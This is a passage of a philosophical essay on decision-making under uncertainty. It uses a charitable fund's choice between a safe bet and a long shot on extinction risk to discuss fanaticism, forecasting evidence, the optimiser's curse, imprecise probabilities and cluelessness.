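Greaves, Thomas and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, which can conflict with wanting to make a difference. When people who want to make a difference are also averse to risk, their preferences can violate stochastic dominance and lead to collective defeat.

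For example, ten donors might each have to choose between saving one person for certain and taking a different one of ten lottery tickets. Exactly one ticket wins, and it saves 20 people. A cautious donor who thinks only about their own contribution prefers saving one person for certain to a 10% chance of saving 20. If all ten donors reason this way, they save ten people, but they would have saved 20 for certain if they had all taken tickets.

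This is a strong reason for a charity to care about the total, but it does not show that everyone must. People may reasonably give extra weight to their families or their promises, and Tarsney argues that they usually still have plenty of background uncertainty. Even someone who cares only about a village has some, because nobody can predict how well its inhabitants' lives will go. But the spread of that uncertainty is much narrower, so the threshold is higher and dominance settles fewer choices.

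### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

If the background matters, what the fund ought to do can depend on how uncertain its trustees are about creatures they will never affect. This conflicts with the claim in *introduction to expected value fanaticism* that "we don't need a telescope to decide what we morally ought to do". According to Wilkinson, philosophers first made this objection to the view that a population's value is its average welfare, which implies that whether having a child makes the world better depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson makes a similar objection to anyone who rejects fanaticism.

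In the fund's case, if research narrowed the spread from 10¹⁴ lives to 10⁹, the trustees would again be free to take the safe bet, even though neither charity had changed. It is strange that a better estimate of how well prehistoric fish lived could release the trustees from an obligation.

Tarsney replies by returning to Methuselah's case. Few people would find it strange that the box affects his choice, because it undermines his only reason for playing safe. Suppose that Alice, a utilitarian, can give other people either 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Her uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe has the same shape as Methuselah's uncertainty about the box, and to a utilitarian it makes no difference who lives the happy years, or where. Alice is therefore in Methuselah's position, and the gamble gives her a better chance of reaching any total she hopes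 for.

The reply works for people who already include distant lives in the total they care about. It will not persuade someone who thinks, as separability implies, that those lives have no bearing on the choice. But the dependence on Egypt is milder here than with average welfare. Adding an independent background never cancels existing dominance, and it never makes the option with the lower expected value dominant. Uncertainty about Egypt can therefore turn an optional long shot into a required one, but it cannot make the fund's better option the worse one. An expected-value maximiser avoids even this dependence by taking the long shot whatever anyone learns about Egypt, but must accept fanaticism.

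## Evidence on how good our estimates are

An agent who accepts fanaticism and maximises expected value still has to estimate the probabilities and values involved. The fund's 10⁻⁹ shift in the probability of extinction and the 10¹⁷ future lives are both assumptions. Research on forecasting gives some idea of how well people can estimate quantities like these.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for identifying "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that this programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to measure the risk of rare catastrophes, so it used questions that would soon have answers.

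An older and much smaller set of forecasts looks further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The table shows the 25-year results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

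| Topic | Forecasters | Average forecast for events that happened | Average forecast for events that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders | Specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who knew in advance how many of these events would happen, but not which ones, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. Every group did better than that, so some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, and describe the questions as easy ones from "a placid period of history".

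The study also provides almost no evidence about small probabilities. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 0.1 and were told to round probabilities below 0.05 to zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it had a one-in-a-billion chance. About 65% of the forecasters' answers were zero.

Other long-range forecasts have also done well on quantities that change slowly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion.

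### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest study of extinction forecasts, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate various risks to humanity, and paid them for accuracy and for persuading each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

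Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when they face little risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. Participants who were most worried about artificial intelligence made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

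Some of the gap in the tournament may be due to who took part. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the formula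 that extended the trend.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and specialists 8.6%. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

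Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so these results do not help to settle the dispute about extinction.

If the fund's grant would remove a fixed fraction of the risk, the grant is six times as valuable when the risk is 6% as when it is 1%. That difference matters little to the fund's choice, because the long shot leads the safe bet by a factor of 100,000. The more serious problem is that none of these forecasters estimated how much a few million dollars would change the risk. Their estimates of the risk itself differ by five percentage points, which is 50 million times the change the fund hopes to make.

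A question's wording can have a much larger effect. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It later gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was one in 15 million. Experienced forecasters may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

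### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which extinction estimates were better, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to record the result. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% are equally likely to be correct. Survival has a probability of 94% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so observing it would move the odds only from 50:50 to about 51:49 in favour of the superforecasters.

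Smaller catastrophes raise the same difficulty. Tetlock and colleagues note that because history runs only once, no one can tell whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war was better than one in four. The proliferation specialists scored better than the other forecasters because they had thought nuclear war less likely and none came, but a single war would have reversed that result.

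Forecasters can usually pool many questions to show that their probabilities are reliable. For example, their 10% estimates are reliable if the events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Researchers would need billions of comparable questions to check a probability of one in a billion this way.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a way to reward effort on questions that will not resolve for decades. Two teams of forecasters with proven records each predict the other team's median forecast, and learn within days how close they came. Because the teams cannot coordinate, each should do best by working out what a careful forecaster would conclude. But if both teams make the same mistake, both will still score well.

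### The optimiser's curse

Even estimates that are right on average mislead someone who acts on the highest one. Suppose the fund uses such estimates to compare 100 programmes that would each save 1,000 lives, and the estimates are typically off by 300 lives. The highest estimate will be about 1,750, because the programme that looks best is the one whose benefit was most overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

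The optimiser's curse also biases choices towards options that people understand poorly. If all the programmes are equally good, but the typical error in their estimates is 50 lives for half of them and 600 for the other half, the best-looking programme in the first half will appear to save about 1,100 lives, and the best-looking one in the second half about 2,350. The fund will therefore nearly always choose a programme from the second half.

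The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior about how good such programmes tend to be. If the prior is right and the fund knows how noisy each estimate is, the combined figures are correct on average, even for the option it chooses. The fund should therefore distrust raw estimates, but it can still choose the option with the highest expected value. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) disputes that the remedy solves the problem. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the fund would need to know how good speculative programmes usually are, and hardly any of them has ever produced a measurable result.

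### When the argument itself may be wrong

A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. When the first term is minute, the second usually decides the total, as in the earlier example of the engineers whose one in a billion became one in a million.

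Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that lives are at stake.

One physics paper put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had just a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The argument had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even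 if most planets had not. The corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹², so fixing the flaw did not reveal a greater risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning behind that figure has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and disaster has even a one-in-10-billion chance in that case, the overall risk is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure makes no difference to any decision.

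The probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that it would be overly bold to put this below 0.15% for the Geneva collider without a further argument. That seems too strict, since most mistakes in a safety argument do not make the machine dangerous, as the Brookhaven case illustrates. Their advice to use several independent arguments is more convincing, because it reduces the risk that all of them fail. The Geneva safety study did this. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if they were instead stable and dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars.

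None of this counts against expected-utility maximisation, because the formula is an ordinary part of calculating a probability. It also doesn't help the fund much. Doubts about an estimate of a tiny risk nearly always raise it, because a probability cannot fall below zero. But the fund's 10⁻⁹ is a difference between two probabilities, so it could be negative. If the reasoning behind the grant is wrong, the grant might do more good than expected or make extinction more likely.

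Some tiny probabilities are well supported. Lottery organisers rely on them, and astronomers put the chance of a very large asteroid impact at about one in a billion a year. A search that cost roughly 100 million dollars ruled out such an impact in the near future. If the impact would have caused extinction and a warning would have allowed people to prevent it, the search was equivalent to cutting the risk by about 10⁻⁷ over a century, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per 3.5 million dollars. That is slightly better than the fund's assumption, and it is based on a physical record of past impacts.

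### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, applies the remedy for the optimiser's curse to charity. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The post describes a beer-rating site that favours well-reviewed beers in the same way, by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the average rating of 3.66 stars. A beer with three perfect reviews is then rated 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 is rated 4.70.

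For charities, GiveWell models both the prior and the error in the estimate as bell curves. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate of x has an error with standard deviation e, the adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose that typical projects are worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate has an error as large as the estimate itself:

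| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim therefore has a lower adjusted value, and GiveWell offers this as a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger. The adjusted value is itself an expected value, so Karnofsky is criticising a way of estimating expected value, not the rule of maximising it.

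The result depends heavily on the bell-shaped prior, under which a project worth 1,000 units is essentially impossible. Its probability density is about 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times lower than that of a typical project, and hardly any evidence could overcome that. If careful research reduced the error from 1,000 to 100, so that the estimate was ten standard errors above zero, the adjusted value would still be only 1.1.

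Suppose the bell curve is replaced with a Cauchy distribution, which also peaks at 1 and has half of its probability between 0 and 2, but has much heavier tails. The careful estimate of 1,000 is then adjusted to about 980, and the rough one to about 2. The rough estimate's adjusted value stays at about 2 however large the claim becomes, provided that the error grows with it. With slightly heavier tails, larger claims would again have higher adjusted values.

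The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of prior, and GiveWell concedes that it is hard to justify one. It is not clear whether the fund should compare its long shot with other projects to prevent extinction, with all charities or with everything people do to help others. A thin-tailed prior seems to give too little probability to very large effects, because projects differ enormously in what they achieve, and the asteroid search looks hundreds of thousands of times better than the safe bet if the future is as large as the fund assumes. Adjusting towards a prior may also count the same doubts twice, because an analyst who reached 10⁻⁹ by marking down a larger number has already made some of the adjustment.

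### Influence that fades

The long shot's value also depends on how long its effects last. Tarsney has modelled this by supposing that an intervention raises humanity's chance of survival by p, and that each later year brings a probability r of an event that cancels the difference. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might arise to fill the gap that human extinction would have left. The chance that the difference remains after t years is about e^(−rt). If v(t) is the value of a surviving civilisation in year t, the intervention is worth

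p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

The fund's numbers are p = 10⁻⁹ and v = 10⁸ lives a year. If v stays constant, the integral is pv/r, or 0.1/r lives. The long shot beats the safe bet's 1,000 lives only if r is below one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. If humanity instead spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r then multiplies the intervention's value by 16, compared with 2 when v is constant.

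Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future is robust for people who maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views of the facts, nearly all of that expected value comes from very improbable scenarios, such as a vast and stable interstellar civilisation.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. Many of them calculate the benefit of reducing the total risk across humanity's whole future, but a grant made today mainly affects the risk in this century. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting ten million centuries, the average risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. People who worry about extinction usually assign a far higher risk to this century, and a grant made now does nothing to keep the risk that low in later centuries.

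If the risk stays constant and every century has the same value v, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv. Even eliminating it would be worth no more than one century of human life. At a risk of 20% a century, the fund's long shot is worth 50 lives. The earlier figure of 250 assumes that the value of each century rises linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. For a shift of a given size, the long shot is worth less the more dangerous the future is.

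Thorstad also objects to the assumption that the Earth will stay full. Birth rates are falling in most of the world. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average from now on, each generation would be less than three quarters the size of the one before, and only about 14 billion more people would ever be born. The fund's shift of 10⁻⁹ would then be worth 14 lives.

Defenders of the larger estimates reply that the present may be unusually dangerous, and that if humanity gets through it, wealth, better institutions or settlements on other planets could keep risk very low afterwards. Thorstad thinks the arguments for such a large and lasting fall in risk are weak. Tarsney answers, as he does about the billion-year future, that the fund should average over the possibilities. Birth rates might also recover at some point in the next million years, and no forecasting record gives much reason to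 rule that out.

Thorstad identifies real mistakes in how people have applied expected-utility maximisation, and correcting them removes most of the long shot's apparent advantage. But a one-in-100,000 chance of the billion-year future still gives the long shot greater expected utility, so trustees who make every correction may have to choose it because of a hypothesis they think is almost certainly false. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is objecting to the rule itself.

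## When the evidence supports no single probability

Averaging over hypotheses about the future requires a probability for each one, and orthodox decision theorists recommend guessing it when the evidence is thin. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many careful people seem not to rely on any such guess.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and four bets pay as follows, in dollars:

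| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference means that

P(red) > P(black).

The second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

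No probability function fits both choices. A curved utility function does not explain them either, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

The obvious explanation is that people like to know the odds. The bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the bet on "black or yellow" has a two-in-three chance. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three. (Experimenters have since measured how common this dislike of unknown odds is.)

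A follower of Savage can say that black and yellow are equally likely on the evidence, so each has a probability of one third. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa added that anyone free to pick the colour could toss a coin between black and yellow. That gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow, so there is no reason to pay extra to bet on red. This is a good reply for the urn, but it relies on the symmetry between black and yellow. The charitable fund has no similar symmetry when it estimates how much its grant would change the risk of extinction.

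### Sets of probabilities

Many philosophers represent beliefs of this kind with a set of probability functions. For the urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton et al., 2025) gives two reasons for using sets. First, when evidence is scarce or conflicting, any single number is arbitrary and misdescribes what the agent believes. Second, a set reflects the evidence better because it can include every function that the evidence does not rule out.

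An agent who weights the probability functions in the set to get a single number needs a reason for those weights, and someone with no grounds for choosing a probability is unlikely to have grounds for choosing exact weights. The edges of the set are somewhat arbitrary too. Defenders of using a set accept this, but reply that it at least avoids adding precision that the evidence doesn't support.

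An agent with a set of probabilities needs a new rule for choosing. Suppose the fund thinks its grant could do anything from raising the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹² to lowering it by 10⁻⁹. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the long shot is then worth between −10⁵ and 10⁸ lives in expectation, while the safe bet is worth 1,000. Here are four well-known rules, with utility proportional to lives:

| Rule | What it permits | The fund's choice |
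|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | The option whose lowest expected utility is highest | Safe bet |
| Hurwicz | The option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility | Long shot, unless the weight on the lowest exceeds about 0.999 |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best according to at least one function in the set | Either |
| Maximality | Any option that no single alternative beats according to every function in the set | Either |

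If w is the weight on the worst case, the Hurwicz rule favours the long shot when

(1 − w) × 10⁸ − w × 10⁵ > 1,000,

which holds for any w below about 0.999. Maximin is the special case in which w is 1. Both rules can explain Ellsberg's choices, provided that w is above one half.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, as here, apart from ties. They can disagree when there are three. Suppose someone must choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if the ball is black, the same bet on yellow, and 30 dollars for certain. Black and yellow have a combined probability of 2/3, so on every probability function at least one of the bets is worth 33 dollars or more. The 30 dollars is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility forbids taking it. But neither bet is better than the 30 dollars on every function, so maximality permits taking the 30 dollars.

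The rules that give the fund a definite answer depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the worst estimate were a fall in risk of 10⁻¹³ instead of a rise of 10⁻¹², the long shot would be worth at least 10,000 lives, and even maximin would favour it. Nobody could use a forecasting record to tell those two estimates apart. The Hurwicz rule depends almost entirely on the top of the range, unless the fund is extremely cautious.

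The long shot breaks even with the safe bet at a shift of 10⁻¹⁴. Under maximality, the fund may therefore take the safe bet only if at least one probability function in its set gives a shift below that. Expected-utility maximisation is the special case of maximality in which the set has one member. Analysts who advise governments often look instead for policies that do acceptably well across many models, an approach best judged by its applications.

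### Cluelessness

So far the example has assumed that the safe bet has no effect on the risk of extinction. But the thousand people it saves will work, vote, have children and use resources, and any of this could slightly change that risk. If the risk rose by just 10⁻¹⁴, the expected number of lives lost would equal the number the programme saves.

Effects like these underlie an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their acts will be. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes two cases. Helping someone across a road may change who is born centuries later, but not helping them could do so just as easily. Greaves thinks an agent may treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. In the harder cases, an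 agent has specific reasons to expect good indirect effects and different specific reasons to expect bad ones, and nothing guarantees that the two sides balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

Mogensen's example of the harder kind is a choice between a charity that provides bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets save lives, which may lead to a larger population. That could speed up economic and technological progress, or it could deplete resources and cause political instability. Kollin and colleagues attach illustrative values:

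| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Ill child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor pays for wishes, and anywhere from a 30% to an 80% chance if the donor pays for nets. The wishes are worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. The nets are worth between 15 and −60, and are better than the wishes only if their chance of running resources out is below 36%. Maximality therefore permits either donation.

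No real donation could change the chance of depletion by 50 percentage points. But the real future is far larger than the table suggests, so a minute change in probability could matter just as much. Many people will reject the whole approach because of this verdict, since they think nets are obviously the better gift. A defender can reply that it seems obvious only that nets do more for the people they reach. Nobody has seen the total effect on everyone who will ever live, so intuition is a poor guide to it.

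### Unawareness, premise by premise

The table at least lists what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has argued in a series of essays from 2025 and 2026 that unawareness makes the problem much worse. The argument has three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring A to B on impartial grounds, people must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would give A's total consequences a higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can reason without limit.
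2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting their idealised selves to rank A above B, below it or level with it. Neither exact expected values nor rough best guesses get round this.
3. Nobody understands the total consequences of any action finely enough.

So a concern for everyone's good, whenever and wherever they live, gives no reason to prefer one action over another. People can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion for those near them, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

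The second premise is that an impartial altruist cares about complete histories of the world but can think only in broad categories, such as "AI takes over". Each category covers countless histories, some much better than others, so its value depends on how likely each history in it is. Another category contains everything that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni represents this uncertainty with a set of probability functions over more detailed scenarios, and counts one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher on every function.

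The third premise rests partly on the history of ideas about doing good. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine medieval people who wanted to benefit the distant future. Such people might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the value of science. DiGiovanni adds that early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. People are also more likely to think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they have missed may differ systematically from the ones they have thought of.

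DiGiovanni illustrates the result with an intervention meant to stop AI systems from escaping human control. One set of estimates looks like this:

| Who or what shapes the long-run future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems beyond human control | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Well-meaning people | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent people | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
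| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.0058** |

DiGiovanni thinks the value of a future shaped by well-meaning people could reasonably be anything from 0.2 to 2.0. If it is 0.2, its contribution falls from 0.0200 to 0.0020, and the total becomes −0.0122. The intervention goes from good to bad, even though it still makes loss of control less likely.

That reversal requires a surprising combination of values, in which a future run by uncontrolled AI, valued at 0.7, is three and a half times as good as one shaped by well-meaning people. A critic can reasonably exclude that combination from the set, and the total stays positive as long as the value in question is above 1.42. Another of DiGiovanni's comparisons is harder to dismiss. In it, all the values stay fixed but the intervention backfires, raising the probability of uncontrolled AI by half a percentage point instead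 of lowering it by the same amount. The total then falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. Safety measures might backfire by making developers complacent, for example, and it is hard to say how likely that is.

### Elga's two bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Suppose an agent's probabilities for some hypothesis H range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

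| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose 10 dollars | Win 15 dollars |
| B | Win 15 dollars | Lose 10 dollars |

Suppose the evidence allows any probability for H from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Maximin judges each bet by its lowest expected value, which is −$5 for A (at 80%) and −$7.50 for B (at 10%), so it tells an agent who considers each bet alone to refuse it. Maximality permits refusing each bet, because neither has a positive expected value at every probability in the range. Under either rule, the agent may therefore refuse both and give up a certain $5. An agent with a single probability for H refuses A only if that probability is above 60% and B only if it is below 40%, so never refuses both.

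The agent can avoid this by planning ahead. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every probability function, so an agent who foresees both offers can resolve to accept B if they refuse A. Elga objects that having refused A should make no difference to whether B is worth taking. This is the same dispute about separability that arose over the money pump for incomplete preferences, and someone who rejected that argument will not find Elga's much more convincing.

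Elga's argument also does not help an agent choose a probability, because it requires only that the agent act on a single one, whichever one it is. The two boards of trustees whose estimates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁰ led them to opposite choices would both pass Elga's test, so the complaint about arbitrariness remains.

Some defenders of precise probabilities cite forecasting results. Rounding good forecasters' probabilities on geopolitical questions makes them less accurate, which suggests that even intuitive estimates can contain more information than the forecasters could explain. This is good evidence for using precise numbers on similar questions, but it doesn't extend easily to questions about extinction, because nobody has been able to score the answers.

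### How wide is the range?

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether rational agents may or must have imprecise probabilities, but they doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they say that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per 100 dollars. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a precise estimate.

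An estimate of 0.001 lives per 100 dollars amounts to 35 lives for the fund's 3.5 million dollars. The safe bet saves 1,000, so ruling out the 0.001 estimate would not be enough to show that the long shot is better. Maximality would require the long shot only if the trustees could rule out every estimate below about 0.03 lives per 100 dollars, including those on which the work does net harm.

Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill are overconfident, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can easily go wrong. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. Even publicising a danger can give ideas to people who want to cause harm. These examples establish that harm is possible, but not that a reasonable person could expect harm on balance,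 which is what the argument needs. A set that includes every probability function the evidence does not strictly refute will nearly always be wide enough to prevent a verdict, so the argument depends heavily on how strict the standard for "reasonable" is.

### Cancelling out and guessing

A simpler reply is that unknown effects cancel out. If the trustees have no idea whether unforeseen consequences will favour the long shot or the safe bet, they can treat those consequences as worth zero on balance and decide on the rest. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which option the consequences favour is different from having reason to think they balance. For instance, someone who discovers a new danger in the long shot has some reason to expect other undiscovered dangers, but perhaps also some reason to think they have been looking mainly for dangers and may have missed benefits. It is unclear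 how these reasons weigh against each other, and nothing suggests that they cancel exactly.

Suppose an agent has rich but conflicting evidence about which of two piles of assorted objects is heavier, and then someone removes a pebble from the left-hand pile. If the agent had a precise probability of 50% that the right-hand pile was heavier, removing the pebble would raise it above 50%, and the agent should bet on the right. If the agent's probabilities ranged from 20% to 80%, each would rise very slightly, and the range would still include values on both sides of 50%. Someone who says that the pebble should decide the bet is assuming that the earlier evidence balanced exactly, which is the point in dispute.

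Another reply is that trustees do better to follow their best guesses about the long-run good than to ignore them, as long as those guesses are right slightly more often than wrong. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has evidence that their guesses are even this reliable. The truth may influence the guesses a little, but so may fashion, self-interest or whatever arguments are circulating, and those influences need not cancel out either.

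One worry is that this argument would also require suspending judgement about everyday choices. No one has listed all the consequences of eating a sandwich, yet nobody suspends judgement about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni's answer is that people understand what sandwiches do to bodies and have a long record of eating them safely. They have no such understanding of an action's total consequences and no comparable record of success, and they have changed their minds several times about what was good. This answer is convincing for the two extremes, but its implications are less clear for cases in between, such as a five-year business plan, which also involves poorly understood mechanisms and unforeseen events. DiGiovanni's test is whether the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and people may disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

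Someone unsure which view is correct might still take the long shot. The fund should take it if precise probabilities are correct, and impartial reasons do not forbid it if cluelessness is correct, so it seems to be the better choice. But this argument works only if impartial reasons are the only ones that count. If they do not settle the choice, other reasons can, and a duty to help people in obvious need would favour the safe bet.

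### Deferring to a better-informed self

Imprecise probabilities lead to gaps in preference, so arguments against such gaps are also arguments against imprecise probabilities. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes gaps that survive small improvements. A person has no preference between A and B and prefers A with a bonus to A, but still has no preference between A with a bonus and B. In Russell's coin-toss example, stochastic dominance requires people with such gaps to prefer one plan to another, even though they know they will have no preference between the results.

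According to one argument, people with gaps in their preferences may defer to their better-informed selves. If they are certain that full information would leave them without a preference, they need not have one now. Deference then conflicts with stochastic dominance, and someone who finds both principles compelling can attribute the conflict to the gaps. According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare cautiously prefers to keep the gaps and compare options by the probabilities of their outcomes, as stochastic dominance does.

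Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that deference is the weaker principle. Suppose one gamble gives a prize plus a bonus on heads and the prize alone on tails, and another does the reverse. Anyone choosing between them knows that they will prefer one result to the other after the toss, but they should still be indifferent beforehand. So it is not always right to adopt an attitude merely because one's informed self is certain to have it, and a defender of deference needs to explain why lacking a preference is a special case.

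They also explain why the bonus should count. Suppose someone cannot rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. A coin toss will decide between them, and the person can choose which career goes with heads and which with tails. One of the two arrangements also adds a one-dollar bonus to the salary in either career. That arrangement offers the same chances of fulfilment and more money, so it is better overall, even though its result is not better than the other arrangement's whichever way the coin lands.

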